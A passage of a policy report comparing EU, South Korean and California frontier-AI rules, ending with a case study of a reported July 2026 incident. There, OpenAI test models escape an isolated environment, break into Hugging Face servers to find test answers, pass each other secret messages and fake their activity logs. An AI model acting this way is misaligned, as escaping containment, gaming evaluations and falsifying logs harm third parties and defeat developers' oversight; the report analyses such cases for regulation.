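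Suppose a developer has signed the code and commits on 1 March to a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, with release planned for September. It notifies the Commission by 15 March. It then has four weeks to approve its Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

The framework must define "systemic risk tiers" for each major risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do. A tier for biological weapons might begin when a model substantially helps a novice make a known agent. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when its models will reach it. The developer must also leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users can bypass safeguards.

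If the risks aren't acceptable by these criteria, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced them. This rule is strict, but its weakness is that the developer chooses the criteria. The code requires the developer to justify them, and the AI Office can object, but a company under commercial pressure still has a strong incentive to choose criteria that its next model will meet.

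During the summer the developer evaluates the model and writes a Model Report, which is much more detailed than the framework. In it, the developer explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes all test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can examine the model's behaviour directly. The developer also provides the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) and outlines how it plans to improve the model over the next six months.

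The report is due by the day of release, so the AI Office doesn't license models and may receive hundreds of pages on the day millions of people start using the product. If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept a shorter interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the rest. The developer must update the report when the reasoning in it no longer holds, and normally at least every six months for the developer's most capable models.

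Outside evaluation caused the most argument. The Act doesn't require it, but the code does unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. CSIS reports that companies thought this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, one of the chairs, insisted that they should not "grade their own homework". After release, the developer must also give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, subject to a similar exception. The developer normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

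Incident reporting has four deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

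The deadline runs from when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then reports every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports, with sensitive parts removed, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This wording gives developers some room to publish very little. CSIS counts publication of the safety framework among the core measures of every frontier law it examined, but the EU relies more on a regulator reading the full documents. This helps protect secrets such as the details of a security weakness, but it works less well if the regulator is short of staff, because outsiders can't easily check what it has missed.

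The code also makes sensible exceptions. For example, its security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief could download the better model instead.

### Who signed and who refused

By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, aren't on the list.

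Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's AI code in 2025. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta claimed that the code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Google signed but voiced similar worries. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

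Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the Act. Meta must show the Commission another adequate way of complying, and it loses any goodwill that signing would bring. Bertuzzi reported that signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines.

It is less clear how much legal protection signatories get. Article 53 gives a formal presumption of conformity only to providers that follow a European harmonised standard, and Samwald and colleagues state in the code's opening pages that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET therefore seems too generous in describing the benefit as a presumption of conformity. A signatory knows what the AI Office expects, which is valuable, but the Office can still find against it.

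xAI's partial signature is a small piece of evidence about which rules companies mind. The safety chapter is by far the longest, and xAI accepted it while rejecting the chapters on copyright and transparency. One company's decision doesn't prove much. Still, it fits the suspicion that large developers find catastrophic-risk rules easier to accept than rules about whose work they trained on.

### Enforcement since August 2026

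The Commission gained the power to enforce the model duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the Commission can now demand information and documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

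The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might hurt a company more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large penalties in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). He thinks the bigger threat to a business is an order to stop using a system until it can prove compliance.

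Insiders can report a provider anonymously through a secure inbox. Firms that build on a model can complain about its developer through a separate channel. The general complaints tool doesn't cover the model duties, so a novelist who suspects that a developer has no proper copyright policy can't use it.

The AI Office soon sent its first formal requests for information, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It asked developers of the most advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. These requests come before any formal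 investigation, and if the answers are inadequate, the Office can test a model itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic attracted the most attention because both disclosed in the summer that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Officials said in a report carried by Euronext that both companies had told the Commission before making the incidents public. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called on providers on 11 September to "get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a recall. He exaggerated in describing the Act as "fully enforced", since the high-risk rules were still almost 15 months away.

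The Commission asked both companies about the incidents in October. It later asked further questions, including some about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson would confirm only the requests for information. As of early December 2026, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings, fines or recalls under the model rules.

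Four months is too short to call this weak enforcement. A more serious doubt is whether the Office can check what companies tell it. In the spring of 2026 it had over 140 staff, more than 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe. That is a respectable team, but one developer's Model Report could occupy much of it for weeks. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil-society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about training computation and test results. They are right that the code produces documents much faster than independent evidence, and their proposal would cost little compared with the possible fines.

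### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI law is the other main example of a broad law that contains model rules. Prabhakar and colleagues describe the country's approach as a mix of development policy and a comprehensive AI statute. The National Assembly passed the law in December 2024. Much of it promotes the industry, through measures such as support for data centres and training data, and a smaller part sets out companies' duties.

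The Act's main category is "high-impact" AI, which resembles the EU's high-risk tier. It covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas. These include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The CV tool would very probably count as high-impact. Unlike the EU's Act, South Korea's has no tier of banned practices.

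A company that offers a high-impact system must have plans for managing its risks and for protecting users. It must be able to explain the system's results and main criteria as far as is technically possible, assign people to supervise the system, and keep records of the steps the company took. It must also tell users beforehand that the product uses high-impact AI. Companies decide for themselves whether a system is high-impact, but they can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

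These duties fall on firms that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that buys a hiring tool and uses it only on its own applicants appears to be a "user", with none of the oversight duties that the EU gives deployers. This would be a gap in the law, because the employer is the one that rejects applicants.

The safety duties for powerful models are separate and don't depend on use. The developer of a model above the compute threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The enforcement decree, which fills in the Act's details, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. For the duties to apply, the model must also use the most advanced technology and pose risks with a wide and serious effect on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

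When the Act took effect, officials acknowledged that no model in the world met the test. Yet Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all released by then, above 10^26 FLOP. Either the ministry doubted the estimates or it thought these models didn't meet the other conditions. If it thought the latter, the ministry has a lot of discretion over whether its model rules apply to anyone.

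The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. It applies to firms that fail to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, large foreign firms that fail to appoint a representative in South Korea, and firms that disobey an order to stop or correct a violation. A developer that neglects the safety duties is therefore fined only if it then disobeys such an order. The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year, so the earliest fines would come in 2027.

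The early evidence on start-ups concerns their readiness to comply. In December 2025, the month before the law was due to apply, Startup Alliance, a South Korean organisation that supports new companies, surveyed 101 AI start-ups and found that only 2 percent had a plan for complying. The figure doesn't show what compliance cost or whether any firm dropped a product. Some firms may also have reasonably decided to wait because the fine was small and there was a grace period.

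### How far the two laws differ

Both laws treat models and uses separately, but the resemblance doesn't go much further.

| | EU model rules | South Korea's model rules |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Systemic-risk duties above 10^25 FLOP or by designation; lighter duties for other general-purpose models | Above 10^26 FLOP, if the model also meets the conditions on technology and risk |
| Risks | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to fundamental rights | Risks to life, physical safety and basic rights |
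| Details of the duties | Code of practice with deadlines and required contents | Mostly general duties, with details from the ministry |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | 30 million won, after a grace period |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the Commission's list of risks. The list is wider than that of any American frontier law, including California's SB 53. A European developer may have to consider whether its model could manipulate voters on a large scale, which is much harder to test than whether it can write a computer virus. Supporters of narrow laws could fairly complain that the wider list leaves safety staff with less attention for each risk. The EU would answer that a model with hundreds of millions of users can damage rights on a scale that no single deployer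 could.

Even the EU's €15 million figure is several hundred times South Korea's maximum fine of 30 million won. A large developer could ignore a fine that small, so the law relies on companies' concern for their reputations and their wish to stay on good terms with the ministry. That may work better than it sounds, especially for domestic firms that also hope for public support, but it is a poor way to restrain a foreign developer that has decided a safety test isn't worth the delay.

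### Could the model rules stand alone?

The EU's model rules could stay in force even if the EU postponed its high-risk duties again, because they have a separate coverage test, list of duties and enforcer, the AI Office. In a sense they already operate without the high-risk duties, since the Commission sent its first formal requests when no provider of a high-risk system had to comply with those duties.

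The information that model providers give to builders connects the two halves. Article 53 requires it partly so that builders can meet their own duties under the Act. With the high-risk rules on hold, the CV firm would receive documents about the model but would have no AI Act duty to check its own training data or let recruiters overrule a score. The information would still be useful, but it would lose much of its legal purpose.

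A stand-alone EU model law would also be broader than California's, because it would keep the copyright and transparency duties for ordinary general-purpose models, the power to designate models as posing systemic risk, and the attention to fundamental rights. But it would do little for an applicant rejected by a biased CV tool. If the tool used a small model built only to score CVs, the model rules would not apply. If it used a large one, the developer would look for systemic risks across millions of users and would hardly notice one employer's unfair shortlist.

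South Korea's model rules couldn't replace the rest of its law in the same way. If the officials' assessment still holds, a law with only the safety duties would apply to no one, and nearly all the Act's practical effect comes from its rules on high-impact uses and on telling people about AI. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP alone wouldn't change this, because the ministry would still have to find that the other conditions applied. Even then, a developer that ignored its safety duties could be fined only after disobeying an order.

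## California's frontier law, SB 53

California has a stand-alone law for frontier AI models, which neither the EU nor South Korea has adopted. SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, mainly requires a few large developers to write down how they handle catastrophic risks, publish the document and follow it. It puts no duties on a firm that sells a CV-screening tool or an employer that buys one. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill a year earlier that would have required much more, and he now wants to revive some of its provisions.

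### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed the legislature in August 2024, aimed to stop people from using very large models to cause "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). The largest developers would have needed outside safety audits and a "kill switch" for their models, and would have faced clearer legal liability if their technology caused harm (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The shutdown duty covered only models that a developer directly controlled, so it would not have applied to copies that others had already downloaded (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). The bill would also have put duties on companies that supply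 computing power for training and created a state Board of Frontier Models.

Wiener argued that governments tend to wait for a new technology to do harm and then regret waiting. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed him, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The audits and liability would have complemented each other, since an auditor can find a problem before release and the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to fix it.

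OpenAI, several other large developers and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, opposed the bill. CalChamber thought it would stifle innovation and threaten California's position as the global centre of the industry.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by their cost and training computation. This left out smaller, specialised models that might prove just as dangerous, and could give the public a "false sense of security". Its standards also did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. A large model would have faced strict standards even for its most basic functions.

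This is close to the case for classifying AI by use, an approach that does little to stop terrorists from misusing a general-purpose model. Newsom's point about small models was stronger, but a bill that covered them would have put duties on many more firms, which would hardly have reassured opponents who worried that it would slow innovation.

In his veto message, Newsom wrote that he agreed with Wiener about not waiting for a catastrophe. Exactly a year later, on 29 September 2025, he signed SB 53. Like the bill he vetoed, it covers models based on training computation, regardless of the setting in which people use them. SB 53 addresses very few of the objections in his veto message, but it requires much less of the companies it covers.

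SB 53 has no shutdown requirement, mandatory audits, special liability for harm, or duties for suppliers of computing power, and it creates no board. It keeps the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which was already in SB 1047, according to the bill-tracking site LegiPlex. The CalCompute part takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Legislators also weakened SB 53 during 2025. According to a September analysis by the California Assembly, to satisfy opponents they removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and took away the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. According to an earlier Assembly analysis, the bill once protected contractors who report risks. The final law protects only employees.

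### Which models, companies and harms it covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general use. A specialised model trained only on DNA sequences would therefore fall outside the law no matter how much computation its training used, although Newsom had named specialised models as a danger in his veto message.

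The count includes later training, so developers can't avoid the law by splitting training into stages. The example model from the start of this report, at 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, is just under the threshold after its original training run. If its developer then spends 5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, the total reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and the model counts as a frontier model.

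A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. The definition depends on how much computation that person used or intends to use, so a small firm that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model would not normally qualify. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that earned $50 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would become "large" only in January 2028. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. In October 2025, only a few models were above the compute threshold (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

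The law defines *catastrophic risk* in two parts. A frontier model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
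- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

The condition about human oversight may exclude attacks in which people direct the model, even though the risk of models helping criminals was one of the original reasons for frontier laws. For example, if a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network and 60 patients died, the attack might not count as a catastrophic risk because people supervised it throughout.

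### The duties in order

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework (the statute's "frontier AI framework"). It must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company.

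The law requires a company to describe its approach to each subject but sets almost no minimum standards. For example, a company must explain how it approaches outside evaluation, but it doesn't have to run a fixed number of tests or give evaluators full access. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can loosen a rule before telling the public.

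Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially changed frontier model. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can put all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a model. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed, explain why, and keep the full version for five years.

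A company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it uses only internally, because the duty begins when outsiders get access. A large developer must instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it chooses another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, which makes sense for information about unreleased models, but the public then depends entirely on the agency to notice a problem.

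All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm:

- access to, or theft or alteration of, a model's weights that leads to death or injury
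- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a developer would not have to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a frontier model's weights if the theft hurt nobody. The EU's code of practice gives signatories five days to report the theft of a model with systemic risk. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines incidents slightly more broadly, to include thefts that damage property, so an employee's job could involve an "incident" that the employer has no duty to report.

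The last group of duties protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever made a report a monthly update. *More on SB 53*, a blog post about a draft of the bill, warned that such procedures would encourage companies to treat compliance as a formality and protect themselves legally. It suggested shielding summaries of the reports from people who sue the company.

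The duties therefore differ considerably on either side of the revenue line.

| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | None | Publish it and comply with it |
| Transparency report | Basic facts | Basic facts and risk assessments |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | None | Send to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Report | Report |
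| False or misleading statements | Banned about catastrophic risk | Also banned about following its own framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | No retaliation, plus an anonymous channel |
| Civil penalty | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the clause that creates it covers only large frontier developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking this penalty. Even for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for model providers is at least 3 percent.

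### Compliance in 2026

The law took effect in January 2026. Its first duties were fairly easy to meet on paper because the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature acknowledged this in the statute. OpenAI, for example, had its Preparedness Framework, and in February it published a safety report with its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model reaches "high" cybersecurity risk, to prevent it from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

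OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work on its own for long periods. It admitted to Fortune that the wording was ambiguous, but pointed out that it had clarified it in the new model's safety report. The Midas Project replied that a company should settle an unclear rule before release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 basically lets a company choose its own safety plan as long as it is honest about it.

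OpenAI may well have the better interpretation of what its staff intended. But a duty to follow a framework has little force if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases the model. Strict enforcement also has a drawback, because a company that faces a penalty for breaking a precise promise will probably make vaguer ones next time. Minimum standards set by the state would reduce this problem, but SB 53 doesn't include any.

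The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing California's laws. In November 2025 it had already announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, but over cyberattacks by its AI agents.

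The Office of Emergency Services should begin publishing anonymised yearly totals of incidents in 2027. The totals may be very low because the law defines incidents narrowly. After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, advocates of stricter rules complained to CalMatters that the reporting threshold was too high to cover these hacks.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, gives the most sympathetic account of the law. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence, which public bodies can check and lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Singer isn't a neutral judge, because he helped write the California study that first proposed this approach, but the reasoning is sound as long as public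 bodies do check the evidence.

The weak part of SB 53 is that no agency has to test a model or confirm a company's results. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this criticism and argues that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety standards and act against a company that releases an unreasonably dangerous model.

### SB 813 and the return of the kill switch

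California partly filled this gap with SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law creates *independent verification organisations*, auditors the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of an AI model or system. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will set the criteria they must meet, including technical expertise and freedom from conflicts of interest. The company being assessed can pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

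From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will ban unregistered auditors from conducting audits for compliance with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports for at least ten years, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

SB 813 explicitly leaves these audits voluntary, whereas the new frontier law in Illinois requires them. The original bill would have protected certified developers against lawsuits for injury or damage, and a later draft presumed that they had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant evidence, but not conclusive evidence. This seems the right choice, since a company could otherwise have paid for an audit and passed much of the risk to victims, though it gives companies less reason to volunteer.

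OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The association worried that California was creating its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready.

Nine days after signing, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). It moved the deadline for the auditors' criteria from January 2028 to May 2027, and brought the registry's deadline forward to December 2027. It also asked for advice on placing auditors inside the large developers' labs, requiring independent checks of their safety documents, and creating a kill switch. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included audits and a kill switch.

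Under the advice, published on 18 November, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and have the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents, and that whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

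The advisers also suggested that officials, not the companies, might assign auditors. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them. SB 813's ban on payment by result doesn't remove that pressure, because an auditor can still lose the next contract.

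None of these recommendations is law. Wiblin, who supports the plan, reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December 2026 and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the recommendations. Wiblin expects a court challenge to be a bigger danger to the plan than Congress.

### What a compute threshold misses

As California's duties become stricter, it matters more whether they fall on the right companies. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is easy to apply before training, spares start-ups, and doesn't require agreement on how to measure danger. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the clear scope that the compute and revenue tests create together.

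It also puts a number on how quickly better algorithms make a fixed threshold outdated: the computation needed for the same ability has often halved about every 16 months. If that continued, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would need, after *t* months:

computation needed = 10^26 ÷ 2^(t/16)

After four years, training a model with the same abilities would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of California's threshold and only slightly above the EU's. SB 53 would not cover that model but would still cover an older, equally capable one that was trained less efficiently.

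Distillation lets a small model acquire much of a frontier model's skill more quickly, by training on the frontier model's output. SB 53 counts the computation used in the small model's own training and any later training, but it doesn't list the computation used to train the larger "teacher" model. A distilled model could therefore stay far below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer that made one would still have to follow its framework for the teacher, but the framework wouldn't have to cover the distilled model.

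Foreign models with published weights are even harder to regulate. A Chinese developer might fall below the compute or revenue threshold, or ignore a penalty that the attorney general would struggle to collect. Once the weights are online, a person in California can download the model and remove its safeguards. SB 53 places no duty on that person or on the company hosting the files.

A model can also become more capable without more training. It may solve harder problems if it has more time to work on each one, or if someone connects it to a browser, a code editor and several copies of itself. Users who had no part in building the model can do much of this.

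Any fixed threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Critics cited by Brookings, a think tank, call this a regulatory cliff. The incentive is probably weak now, because publishing a framework costs little compared with a frontier training run. It would grow if California required audits.

### Updating the threshold, or regulating the company

Regular updating is the simplest remedy. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must prefer tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. The legislature has to pass a new law to adopt any recommendation, because it removed the attorney general's power to adjust the scope. California passes hundreds of bills a year, so this may work there, but Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts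 that it would suit a federal law.

Lowering the threshold would cover efficient models, but also many that are no longer near the frontier. Raising it would keep the law narrow as training runs grow, but miss more of the efficient models.

California added a revenue test to SB 53 to spare small firms, but the test also exempts a company with little revenue and a very powerful model from the framework duty. Such a company can exist because investors can pay for a huge training run long before customers pay for the product. Bommasani and colleagues saw the same weakness in cut-offs based on company size, and *More on SB 53* objected to the exemption while the bill was still a draft.

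Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more thorough change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would apply to whole companies, chosen by a trait such as spending on AI research and development. Spending is a better test than revenue because it would include a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell. Regulators could then examine how the company protects its weights, uses its unreleased models and makes decisions about safety, without arguing over whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

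SB 53 already regulates companies as a whole to some extent. Its rules on internal governance, security and whistleblowers concern how a company behaves, and a large developer's framework covers all its frontier models together. But the law applies to a company only if it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. If coverage depended on spending instead, a large laboratory would stay covered after switching to smaller, more efficient models, and the rules could also extend to its distilled models.

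If powerful models become cheap, neither company-based rules nor compute thresholds would cover a small firm that matched last year's frontier model for a few million dollars. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

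## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated computing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California's SB 53, which had been in force for six months, covers OpenAI and addresses dangers including loss of control over a powerful model. But the state's emergency office concluded that OpenAI had nothing to report. Four months after the break-in, the state sued OpenAI, apparently under older and much more general laws.

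### From the break-in to the lawsuit

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call the intrusion the first known case of unreleased AI systems carrying out a cyberattack on their own.

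Hugging Face stopped the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI revealed its role on 21 July. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, showed that it had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that in late May an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet from their test environment, and that an alert in June didn't stop the evaluation.

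California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), and filed the lawsuit on 16 November.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

OpenAI knew about the intrusion by 21 July, so any report would have been due by 5 August under SB 53's 15-day deadline. OpenAI had to report the intrusion only if it was one of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident.

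Two of them, tampering with a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone dies or is injured. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt, so the intrusion doesn't count as either.

Another is harm from a catastrophic risk. The intrusion closely matches part of the definition of catastrophic risk, since models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it fell far short of the casualties or property damage that the law requires.

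That leaves deception, the only kind that doesn't require actual harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena examined its three conditions and found each open to dispute.

They were unsure whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because the public didn't yet know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the groups found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking those logs looks a lot like deceiving the developer.

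The second condition depends on what the test was designed to do. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too strong, because the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. Arnold and Llerena thought the intrusion arguably met the second condition.

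The last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities add some risk, and an intrusion with limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. OpenAI made this defence a little harder by calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. It could still reply that this isn't evidence of a disaster on the scale SB 53 requires.

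So the deception clause might apply, but only if the intrusion meets every condition. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He spoke more than two weeks before METR's findings came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

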